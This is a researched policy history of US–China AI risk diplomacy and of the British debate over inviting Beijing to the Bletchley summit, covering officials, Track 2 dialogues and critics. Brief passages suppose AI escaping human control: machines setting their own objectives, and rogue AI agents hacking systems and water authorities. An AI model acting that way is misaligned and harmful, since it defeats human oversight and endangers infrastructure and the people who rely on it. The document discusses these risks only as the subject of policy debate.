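Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. This decision is easier to reconstruct than Sunak's, because many of the Americans involved have since talked about the period. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), in *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, drew on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. They had no access to internal Chinese records, and they warn that the officials may exaggerate their own successes. The officials also have little reason to share credit with think tanks, so their silence about outside advice proves less than Cuéllar's silence did in the British case.

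On this account, AI was central to Biden's China policy as a field of competition. His officials treated technology as the heart of their strategy and used export controls and industrial policy to protect the American lead in chips and AI. Talking to Beijing about the risks of AI was a much smaller part of the policy. The administration also wanted "guardrails", arrangements to keep competition from turning into accidental war or global catastrophe, but its work on them focused mainly on military contacts and climate change. AI safety mattered too, Chivvis and Hsia write, but "only entered the discussion late in the administration".

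### After the balloon

Washington and Beijing were barely talking in the first months of 2023. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, was about to visit Beijing when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States. He postponed the trip, an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, and Beijing suspended official channels and froze out the American ambassador. During the crisis the Chinese military declined repeated requests for a call from the defence secretary and the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. Chivvis and Hsia call it a wake-up call that a slow balloon that posed no physical threat had brought relations to a halt.

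Contact resumed through Cui Tiankai, a retired diplomat and former ambassador to the United States. Beijing sent him on a fact-finding trip to Washington and New York, and the White House used him as a back channel. In May Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, in Vienna for more than 15 hours over two days. They met again in Malta in September, and Wang came to Washington on 27 October to finish preparing the Woodside summit. The hardest subjects in this channel were Taiwan, technology competition and the war in Ukraine. Chivvis and Hsia do not mention AI risk when describing these three meetings.

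Sarah Beran, who worked on China at the National Security Council (NSC), said the channel was meant to create predictability, as "something to stand in for trust". She thought a long list of deliverables was "the wrong metric for success". An administration that thinks this way can agree to discuss AI without proof that Chinese officials fear an AI catastrophe, as long as it believes that not talking is dangerous. The engagement camp spent much of 2023 documenting a shared fear of AI catastrophe, but the Chinese balloon incident had already given Washington a reason to talk that didn't depend on one.

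### The Woodside package

Officials began negotiating the summit's results in late summer. The Americans most wanted help with fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that drug gangs make from chemicals produced largely in China. China agreed that its police would act against the producers, and in return the United States agreed to quietly lift sanctions on a police forensic institute that it had blacklisted in 2020 over repression in Xinjiang. Biden's staff had first asked the intelligence agencies whether lifting the sanctions would worsen human rights abuses, and the agencies said the effect would be purely symbolic. China also agreed to restore contacts between the two militaries.

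The two presidents talked for more than four hours, covering AI along with fentanyl, military contacts, climate, Iran and Taiwan. Six months later, Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) listed AI third in its summary of the package. Chivvis and Hsia don't describe either side trading anything for the AI talks. Each side promised only to meet, which required almost nothing of either.

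Several parts of the American government had reasons to put AI on the agenda with Beijing. In May 2023 The Japan Times (2023) carried a report that the Pentagon and the NSC regarded the chip restrictions of October 2022 partly as arms control. Without the chips, the Chinese military might build AI weapons more slowly, which would give the White House time to work out rules for such weapons. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, had proposed 12 non-binding norms for military AI at a meeting in The Hague, including that humans should always control the launch of nuclear weapons. Her proposal got little notice, according to a column reprinted from the Financial Times, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*. Officials were therefore already looking for rules, which would have little effect unless China accepted them.

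According to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), the White House's main fears about AI by early 2024 were cyberattacks, misinformation, and faster development of chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and rogue states. These dangers come more from widely available models than from armies, and they resemble those Britain had put at the centre of the Bletchley summit.

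Bletchley may have made the item easier to accept. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, shared the opening stage there with China's Wu Zhaohui, and both countries signed the declaration that day. Two weeks later, both presidents could say, without conceding anything new, that AI was risky and that governments should discuss it. But Bletchley probably didn't start the process. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Chinese and American representatives had been preparing for months before the commitment at Woodside. If so, they were talking about AI by early autumn at the latest, while Britain was still arguing over its guest list.

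### What officials said they wanted

It took another six months to arrange a meeting. Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. Sun and Liu (2024), two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported soon afterwards in *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* that the two sides had agreed in Bangkok to hold a first AI dialogue. Chivvis and Hsia say both that the Bangkok talks lasted over 12 hours and focused on Taiwan and North Korea, and that Sullivan went to lay the groundwork for talks on AI. Both can be true, but the focus on Taiwan and North Korea suggests that AI got little of the time. Blinken and Wang settled the plan for the dialogue when they met in Beijing in late April. American officials briefed reporters on 10 May, and the NSC announced the delegation on 13 May, the day before the talks.

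The officials described modest aims. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (Han, 2024) reports that the two governments would compare how they define "risk" and "safety", explain what each was doing at home and exchange views on international governance. The officials didn't expect a joint statement. One told reporters that "intense competition requires intense diplomacy" to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (NY1, 2024). Another cited the Cold War, when the United States negotiated with Moscow on nuclear dangers.

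US officials were firmer about the limits of the talks than about their aims. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessLive, *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024), one official ruled out "any form of technical collaboration" and joint work on frontier research, and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". The delegation would also complain about China's use of AI in military and national security work. A second official hoped to find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries".

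Tarun Chhabra of the NSC led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. In a later interview quoted by Chivvis and Hsia, Chhabra summed up the administration's technology policy as "pushing back in the tech war" that China had waged for decades. Choosing him made it hard for critics to call the talks soft, and it fits the administration's description of them as part of a strategy to "invest, align and compete". Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, who did not run the talks, sounded less guarded. He said the channel would let the two countries "find areas to collaborate" while they competed elsewhere.

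These aims fairly closely match one of the engagement camp's five claims, that governments could keep safety apart from technological rivalry. Washington tried to do so by refusing in advance to discuss the rivalry. Beijing had not accepted that separation. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Beijing sent foreign policy experts to Geneva who wanted relief from export controls.

### Kissinger, Xi and Foreign Affairs

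The best-known outsider to call for such talks was Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser had opened relations with Communist China in 1971. He took up AI late in life. At MIT in 2019 he doubted that arms control could work for AI, because a rival's ignorance would be one of the best weapons and sharing information would be much harder than with nuclear arms (*AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*, MIT Technology Review, 2019). By November 2022 he had changed his mind. He called AI the new frontier of arms control and warned of "a mad race for some catastrophe" if the leading powers didn't limit it (quoted by Ignatius in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*).

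In July 2023, at the age of 100, Henry Kissinger flew to Beijing and met Xi. The public evidence doesn't show that this was when AI became part of the US-China relationship. His quoted remarks to Xi, in a Reuters report printed by Dawn (2023), were about the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 and the importance of Taiwan to China. Chivvis and Hsia describe the trip without mentioning AI and think that Beijing was appealing to nostalgia for a warmer period.

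There is better evidence that Kissinger could reach officials. A source told the South China Morning Post (*Henry Kissinger's 'heart-to-heart' talks with Xi Jinping in China*) that the trip had been planned for months and that both sides expected him to convey his view of Chinese thinking to Washington. Global Times (2023) quoted the State Department's spokesman as saying that Kissinger did not represent the government but had briefed officials on such contacts before. Others thought he no longer had much influence. James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, told Semafor (*Henry Kissinger meets Xi Jinping in Beijing*) that the visit was "nostalgia at best". Kissinger could have raised AI with both governments that summer, but nobody who took part in the meetings is on record as saying that he did.

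Kissinger made his case publicly on 13 October 2023, when he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). Two years of discussions with technology leaders had convinced them that the danger of catastrophe was serious enough for governments to act before they fully understood it. They drew on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build weapons that could destroy both of them but still found "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted to start a war by mistake or to see nuclear arms spread to other states or terrorists. Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a short time to find similar common ground.

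Kissinger and Allison saw three differences between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons. Private companies were developing AI, and they would give too little weight to national interests. Inspectors could count warheads, but they couldn't see an advance made in a laboratory or in somebody's head. And arms control negotiations had taken decades, whereas some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years. Kissinger and Allison also rejected a pause in development and a single global regulator, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

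The second difference weakens their own proposal. They wrote that constraints had emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, but called for arms control on a technology that neither side can verify, without explaining how it would work. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* made a different objection, that Beijing was unlikely to help build a system to limit the spread of AI while Washington was using export controls to keep AI chips from China.

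Their immediate request was modest, however, and needed no verification. They wanted Biden and Xi to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November and talk privately about AI. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The two leaders would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, on the model of Track 2 diplomacy. Kissinger and Allison said they were confident that this would be productive, based on their talks with "key scientists in both governments", whom they didn't name.

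### Quieter channels

The longest-running dialogue, little known outside the field, began in 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua started bringing together experts on AI in national security. They met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl wrote that the two teams had agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and stay under human control, and that only humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The group had worked discreetly, "in part to help lay a path" for the governments to deal with each other on these questions.

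Hass and Kahl, who were well placed to know, did not claim that the dialogue had led the governments to follow that path. Hass had worked on China in government, and Kahl had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy until July 2023. David Edelman, another former official on the American team, acknowledged the limits of such dialogues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Hass. He said that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, and rely on outsiders to scope out directions for them. Governments could then adopt or ignore the ideas with "total deniability". He didn't think a Track 2 dialogue could ever claim better access than an official one. Deniability is useful to diplomats, but it also means that the record wouldn't show whether a dialogue had succeeded or failed.

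AI companies held their own talks with Chinese experts. Scientists and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met them in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Chinese experts included people from Tsinghua. The Financial Times broke the news only in January 2024, in a report summarised by Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation body that mostly works on the Middle East, organised the meetings. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. An unnamed participant said that the White House had known the meetings were planned, as The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*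 (2024) relayed. Officials apparently let the meetings go ahead, but this account doesn't show that anybody reported back to them or that they asked.

The scientists' dialogue at Ditchley Park that October went furthest in addressing the risk of catastrophe. Bengio and Yao convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former technology executive who ran an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to Concordia AI, the participants wanted governments to register powerful models, require outside audits and agree on red lines that would force developers to shut a system down. They also asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. Concordia expected the Chinese conveners' names to help the proposals in China but did not mention their reception in Washington. American officials included none of these demands when they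 described their aims before Geneva.

After Woodside, analysts outside government were writing for a scheduled meeting. In January 2024 Graham Webster and Hass, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, advised both governments to choose a few concrete, tractable issues or risk "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". Matt Sheehan suggested to Axios a commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which would require few concessions and be "meaningful symbolism". In April Hass and Kahl recommended that officials discuss military uses of AI, attacks on infrastructure such as hospitals and dams, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes in elections. Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, was vaguer, writing in *Navigating the Complex World of AI* (2024) that the two countries should balance competition and cooperation.

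### Three kinds of influence

Outsiders might have caused the talks, shaped their agenda or supplied people who already knew each other. The evidence is weakest that they caused the talks.

Kissinger and Allison published an article calling for Biden and Xi to discuss AI around the San Francisco meeting, and the two leaders did so five weeks later, but the article may not have been the reason. Officials had been negotiating the summit since late summer, Sullivan and Wang had met in Malta a month before the article appeared, and AI may already have been on the agenda. If it was, the article can't have put it there, although Kissinger's private conversations still could have. If AI was added only in the second half of October, when Wang was preparing his trip to Washington, the article is a plausible reason. Chivvis and Hsia don't say when AI was added, but notes from the Malta meeting could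 probably settle the question.

The reasons officials gave provide little evidence that Kissinger and Allison influenced the decision. Their article and the briefing before Geneva both make the Cold War comparison, but American diplomats have used it for decades to defend talking to rivals. The article also proposed that each side describe its own safeguards, but almost any first meeting would probably begin that way. Its most distinctive proposal, a joint advisory group of scientists, has no counterpart in the Woodside package or the plans for Geneva. AI was one of many topics at the Woodside meeting, while the article had called for "extended" discussion of one of the most consequential issues facing Biden and Xi.

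The talks would probably have happened without Kissinger, the companies or the scientists. The administration wanted more channels after the balloon incident, its arms control officials wanted rules for military AI, and both countries had just signed the Bletchley declaration. But the administration could easily have left AI out. Robert Trager said in early November, in an interview for Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that many in the American government hoped export restrictions would be enough to govern AI. An administration with that hope could have agreed only on fentanyl and military contacts at Woodside and still called the summit a success. The outsiders may have made AI seem a respectable subject for presidents, but that influence would be hard to measure.

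The agenda is easier to check, because the outsiders published their advice and the officials then described their plans. The officials mostly did not follow the advice. Webster and Hass had recommended discussing a few concrete issues, but an official said before Geneva that Washington expected to discuss "the full range of risks" and would not prejudge specifics. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about military AI, but the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) listed neither the Pentagon nor China's defence ministry among the participants. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce. Officials said that the talks would deal with risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", which is similar to the language used at Bletchley.

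Two items look closer to the analysts' work. The governments planned to compare their definitions of "risk" and "safety". In Munich in February 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed the first six entries of a glossary that set each government's published definitions side by side, but those entries were terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The officials may have borrowed the method, or they may just have noticed that they were using the same words for different things. The other item, human control of nuclear launches, had supporters at Brookings and Carnegie. But the State Department had already been pressing China and Russia on it, and Jenkins had put it in her norms a year before Sheehan suggested it, so the analysts seem to have backed an existing government policy. Before Geneva, officials would not say whether they hoped for such a pledge.

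The case for personal contacts is stronger, though still modest. After five years of meetings, a few former American officials knew Tsinghua's security scholars well enough to argue about definitions with them. The Brookings–Tsinghua group, the company meetings and the Ditchley dialogue all drew on Tsinghua, which supplied most of the Chinese participants. Anyone in Washington who wanted to know what that circle thought could ask several people. But this overlap also makes the channels weaker as evidence, since three reports of Chinese concern may come from colleagues at the same university.

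It is unclear whether these acquaintances mattered to the officials who went to Geneva. Chhabra and Center were serving officials and could work through embassies. Kahl joined the dialogue after leaving government, so he could tell its participants what the Pentagon thought, but Track 2 influence depends on ideas passing from the dialogue to the government. The strongest evidence against Hass's side comes from Hass himself. In the 2026 podcast he called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If the planners had heard from participants in the dialogue, which existed partly to prepare for such meetings, they should have been warned about this mismatch.

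### Statesmen and safety researchers

In Britain, the people who argued for including China were MPs, a former chief scientific adviser, GovAI and a physicist from an AI safety charity. The American argument, at least as published, came largely from elder statesmen and security scholars who had started out working on nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison wrote the most prominent article and Brookings published the most detailed advice, and both started from arms control. GovAI had started from what a summit could do for the governance of frontier models.

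The contrast doesn't hold for the private channels. Two of the three dialogues that met in 2023 belonged to people who build AI or study its dangers, and the company meetings are the only ones that a participant has said the White House knew about in advance. The agenda officials chose for Geneva was also closer to the concerns of the AI safety groups than to those of the security scholars. Washington arrived at that agenda through its own worries about terrorists and cyberattacks and through Bletchley, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the safety groups influenced it, but it is evidence against the idea that Kissinger's circle set the terms.

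By then, foreign-policy and AI specialists were already borrowing from each other. Kissinger and Allison had spent two years talking to technology leaders. On 31 October 2023, IAPS published its guide to running AI safety dialogues. Three researchers, including GovAI's Fynn Heide, had studied the literature on Track 2 diplomacy for the guide. By February 2024, Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese regulation, was proposing a nuclear pledge.

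Among retired diplomats, Cui Tiankai of China had the best-documented effect on the talks. Former American officials describe how he helped reopen the channel through which Sullivan and Wang later arranged the Woodside summit. He had no known interest in AI.

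## How strong was the case against including Beijing, and how was it answered?

Opponents of the invitation to Bletchley published much less than its supporters. Most were politicians who made their case in letters, interviews and press statements, often in a sentence or two. Air Street Press gave the fullest version in September 2023. It argued that Beijing regulated AI mainly to keep political control and that China had a long record of subverting international bodies. It called global governance of AI a "pipe dream" and concluded that democracies should reach agreements among themselves. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, also distrusted Beijing's motives and promises. On 26 October, six days before the summit opened, she published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation.

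### What Beijing means by safety

Truss wrote that the Chinese government saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. Air Street had already offered evidence for this view. China's 2022 rules on synthetic media refer to "correct political direction", and its rules on generative AI forbid content that subverts state power. Air Street added that the Chinese state used AI to repress Uighurs in Xinjiang, and so had no interest in obeying the limits it set for private companies.

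Air Street is a venture investor's publication, so it had a commercial interest in how far governments regulate AI. But anyone can check its quotations from the Chinese rules, and they fit Sheehan's finding that information control came first.

Supporters of the invitation hardly disputed the description. Chatham House, which defended the decision two days before the summit, noted that the government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and mentioned the 2021 hack of Microsoft's systems, which Britain and its allies blamed on Chinese state-backed actors. It argued that Britain could not lead on AI governance without China, and that China's detailed regulations and wide use of AI would have effects far beyond its borders. It wanted the government to be cautious and to "play the long game".

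On the day of Truss's letter, Sunak (2023) gave his own defence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers. His argument needed to assume very little about Beijing's intentions. He warned of terrorists building chemical or biological weapons, criminals carrying out cyberattacks and, in the least likely case, people losing control of AI altogether. A government that wants to control everything has its own reasons to fear all of these. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, made the same point three years later, saying that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans did (Robles and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). He was guessing at Beijing's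 motives, but his guess does not assume that Beijing is liberal or benevolent.

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy on China, accepted most of Truss's premise but still welcomed the invitation. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that he feared "bad rulers" would use AI to detect dissent before it happened, and thought China might be one of them. But he also thought it wrong to shut China out of the conversation before it had started.

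The objection is stronger when applied to what governments discuss once they meet. Governments that disagree about censorship can make progress in talks about biological weapons or loss of control, but probably not in talks about surveillance or elections. They also risk signing a text about "safety" while interpreting the word differently. Later events can settle whether Chinese policy focuses more on catastrophic risks over time.

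### Promises

Truss predicted that China would not "abide by anything agreed at this kind of summit", citing its "cavalier attitude to international law". Air Street gave two precedents. The first was China's record at the World Trade Organization. Air Street said China was still violating many of the market-opening commitments it had made on joining in 2001. The second was its conduct at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets technical standards and in which only states can negotiate. China had tried to move internet standards there from bodies that include companies and civil society. Air Street also said Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had promoted a new internet protocol that would let network operators read and block traffic, and that China made company delegates take their phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted.

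The two precedents support different conclusions. The trade commitments were binding and costly, and China had strong economic reasons to evade them. The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to almost nothing, so China had little to break. Truss's prediction matters more as agreements become more demanding, and would be a serious objection to a treaty limiting what the two countries may build.

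The ITU example concerns a government trying to rewrite rules rather than break them. By Air Street's own account, democracies had rallied and blocked many of these attempts, which they could do because they were voting members of the same organisation. Air Street sensibly concluded that democracies must resist, but its example shows them resisting from inside a body that included China.

China was also selective about what it signed. It stayed out of the American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 45 countries were backing when Biden met Xi in November 2023, and at Bletchley it did not agree to a proposal on testing AI models. A government that signs everything with no intention of complying would probably have accepted both. The less flattering reading is that Beijing signs whatever requires it to give up nothing, in which case its signature on the Bletchley Declaration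 was sincere but not worth much.

Sunak answered his critics on the summit's second day. He said that some had argued Britain should not invite China and others that it could never get an agreement with China, and that "Both were wrong" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023)). China's signature refuted anyone who had predicted that it would refuse to sign, but the declaration was only a day old, too recent to test Truss's prediction that China would sign and not comply.

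American politicians raised the same doubt, and some applied it to their own side. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, who said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind "the next two presidents". He wanted a law that kept a human in charge of nuclear launches whatever the two leaders agreed. The argument about Chinese bad faith leaves out the possibility that an understanding between leaders will lapse because American voters elect someone else.

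In 2026 Democrats made the complaint about broken promises. In September Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, accused China of "breaking nearly every trade promise it has made" (IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*). He was talking about farm goods and rare earths. Beijing's record on these is relevant to an AI agreement, but whether compliance can be checked matters more. The United States can count soybean shipments, but nobody defending the invitation in 2023 explained how the verification that Drexel wanted for AI would work. They did not have to for Bletchley, where the governments promised little that anyone could verify.

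### The researcher in Parliament

Duncan Smith, whom Beijing had sanctioned, told Channel 4 News (2023) on 11 September that China should not be at the summit. He was prompted by a row that began when the Sunday Times identified one of two men arrested in March 2023 on suspicion of offences under the Official Secrets Act as a parliamentary researcher, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China slams UK spying reports as political farce and malicious slander* (2023). The Daily Mail quoted him that week as saying that China was a threat and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*. He later said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

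In the Commons, the government answered that Britain must be able to "look the Chinese in the eye" and call out unacceptable behaviour, as Sunak had just done with Li Qiang (Hansard, *Security Update*, 2023). This is a good reason to keep meeting Chinese leaders, but a weaker one for inviting them to Bletchley, since Sunak had complained to Li at the G20 without an AI summit. Cleverly gave a more specific answer. He described British policy as protecting the country's institutions, aligning with partners and engaging where it served the national interest, and he put the summit in the last category.

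Critics had some grounds to suspect that the government had other reasons for wanting good relations with China. Heren reported that Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, backed "a constructive relationship" with the country during the same dispute. But other reasons, if the government had them, would not make its stated reason false.

Duncan Smith's objection is also very broad. If engaging with a government that spies on Britain is always weakness, Sunak should not have met Li at the G20 either. Governments routinely talk to countries that spy on them. Britain's worries about Chinese espionage went well beyond this one case. MI5, the domestic security service, warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people, according to the South China Morning Post.

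It is hard to know whether an invitation looks weak, because observers differ. If Beijing had seen it as weakness, one might expect its newspapers to gloat. China Daily's editorial *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) did call the government's lack of autonomy "pathetically self-evident", but it was referring to Britain's deference to Washington and to anti-China politicians at home. The editorial is propaganda and poor evidence of what Xi thought, though it does show that hesitating over the guest list did not protect Britain from looking weak.

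The spying case could not settle the matter either. Both men denied wrongdoing, prosecutors dropped the charges before trial, and MPs including Duncan Smith were still arguing about the case in October 2025, as recorded in Hansard's *China Spying Case* (2025). A conviction would have confirmed what most MPs already believed about Chinese intelligence, but it would not have shown whether Chinese officials were worth talking to about biological weapons.

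### Friends first

Some opponents were open to talking to China eventually but thought 2023 was too early. Japan took this position, and Air Street argued for it on the grounds that even experts in democratic countries disagreed about what to govern. Some wanted to prevent catastrophes, others to set standards for fair use or to widen access to the technology. They proposed copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, the physics laboratory CERN or the UN's climate panel, which do quite different jobs. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and his co-authors had compared four possible kinds of institution and endorsed none of them. With so little agreed among democracies, Air Street thought it "reckless" to add an adversary with a clear philosophy of its own.

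Sunak accepted much of this diagnosis. He said in his speech that the world did not have "a shared understanding of the risks", and he took that as a reason to bring everyone together. The summit would aim for a first international statement on the risks and an expert panel modelled on the one for climate change. These were much smaller steps than the institutions Air Street was attacking, and countries can agree on a description of a danger more easily than on who should police it.

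Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, argued that having one safety method for China and another for the rest of the world "would not be safe" (City A.M.'s *UK minister*). Huw Roberts had made a similar point about dangerous biological information. The argument is convincing for the long term but doesn't establish that China had to be there at the start. American companies built most of the leading models in 2023, and Matt Clifford thought Beijing felt far behind. An agreement among democracies would have covered most frontier models for a while.

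But inviting China did not stop the democracies from agreeing among themselves. The G7 continued its Hiroshima process, and Sunak held a meeting of like-minded governments on the summit's second day. Air Street feared that an "amorphous global forum" would be hijacked, but that would require a forum with rules to write or votes to win, and Bletchley had neither. The fear would become more reasonable if the summits became a permanent institution, and China Daily was already describing the event as the start of a regular series for drafting rules.

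### What Beijing gets out of talking

A different worry is that China would use talks for purposes that have little to do with safety. On the day of the Geneva talks, Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at Carnegie, told the South China Morning Post he thought a key motive for China was the "insight and influence" it expected to gain from international discussions, even if Washington refused to cooperate on developing AI. Another was to present itself as a responsible power ready to lead in global governance. Zhao was explaining Chinese behaviour and did not oppose the talks, but sceptics could use every part of his account.

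Chinese officials might learn something valuable from meeting their counterparts, such as which dangers Western governments take seriously and how they test for them. Seely, who supported the invitation, recognised the risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, went further in May 2026, when he told Semafor that a new AI dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property, but he didn't explain how. Spies can steal trade secrets by hacking companies or recruiting their staff whether or not diplomats are meeting. The danger is greater when scientists or companies exchange technical work, which the American side had ruled out before Geneva.

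A Carnegie Endowment commentary from October 2024 answered the objection by focusing on particular areas of cooperation. These came from a statement by scientists and included methods for convening safety authorities in an emergency and a framework for assuring that models are safe. The commentary argued that Britain and China could pursue them without adding to China's offensive capabilities or revealing what Western countries could do. That seems right about emergency contacts, but safety assurance is harder because a detailed account of how to find a dangerous capability may also help somebody build one. Refusing particular requests is another safeguard. Semafor noted a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

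Both sides hoped the talks would raise their standing with other countries. Han reported that a US official told reporters before Geneva that Washington's approach to safety would have more credibility in much of the world "if we're seen as engaging seriously" with China. Seely expected open and closed societies to compete for influence over countries in the middle, in India, the Middle East and South America. If these countries judge the two powers partly by their willingness to talk, refusing would also have hurt Washington's standing. Neither Zhao's account nor the official's shows who would gain more. Evidence for that would have to come from how other governments later voted and which AI rules they copied.

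The fear that Beijing would use the talks against export controls proved well founded. At Geneva the American delegation complained about China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese delegation protested American "restrictions and pressure", according to AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) emphasized Beijing's "firm stance" on the restrictions and quoted Chinese scholars who blamed Washington for turning AI into a weapon of competition.

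But Beijing got no visible concession in Geneva. Global Times complained that the Biden administration was preparing further limits, this time on access to advanced AI models. The American delegation could listen to Beijing's complaints without acting on them, and it had brought complaints of its own. The practical drawback was the time both sides spent repeating old arguments. That is a criticism of how the governments ran the meeting, and better preparation might have helped.

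### Critics in Congress

Republicans in Congress were warning about talks with China before there were any on AI. In 2023 Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Mike Gallagher, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote with two colleagues to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They urged her to abandon a possible working group that would discuss export controls with Beijing, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul & Lawmakers Urge Commerce Secretary Raimondo to Abandon Chinese Working Group*. They worried, much as critics of the Geneva talks did, that regular meetings would give Beijing a place to press for looser controls.

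On the day Biden met Xi at Woodside, Gallagher said Washington had made "repeated concessions" over the past year while Beijing had done nothing about fentanyl, Taiwan or espionage. In his statement, *Chairman Gallagher on San Francisco Welcoming Xi Jinping with Open Arms* (2023), he asked Biden to stop accommodating the Chinese Communist Party. He and 12 other Republicans also wrote to Biden asking him to reverse policy. McCaul and Young Kim, a California Republican, supported diplomacy in general but wanted Biden to spend his time on allies instead of "more useless photo ops" with Xi (Office of Rep. Young Kim, 2023).

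These were objections to Biden's whole approach, and AI was a small part of it. The day after Woodside, The Washington Times reported that critics were warning Biden not to trust China on AI. The expert it quoted, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, accused the Chinese government of lying. But his advice required Biden to talk to Xi about AI, because he wanted Biden to tell Xi "publicly and privately" that using AI to interfere in the 2024 elections would bring a strong response.

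Of the critics' objections, McCaul and Kim's complaint that such meetings achieve nothing can be checked most directly against later events. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who favoured new talks, conceded in May 2026 that earlier dialogues had "ended in failure". The critics of 2023 had also expected the talks to do harm, through concessions or the appearance of weakness. Failure does not prove that they did, and neither harm is easy to find in the Geneva meeting itself.

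By 2026 a Republican president was talking to Beijing, and opinion no longer followed party lines. When the Trump administration planned its own AI talks in May, James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, supported them because the United States and China were the two main innovators and would need some international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was the most doubtful of the three.

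Most of the criticism that autumn concerned what Trump got from Xi. In September, shortly before the two governments announced what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), at least 19 Senate Democrats signed a statement saying that Xi's visit had put pageantry ahead of substance on AI and other issues (Reuters, *US Democrats criticise lavish Trump-Xi summit as lacking substance*). They also attacked Trump for loosening restrictions on sales of high-end chips to China. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, would have advised against inviting Xi to a state dinner but hoped for progress on AI (Boston 25 News, *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome*).

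Other Democrats wanted more talks. Twenty-nine House members signed a letter calling for a dialogue on "dangers that neither country can manage alone" (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Cleverly had used much the same reasoning in 2023.

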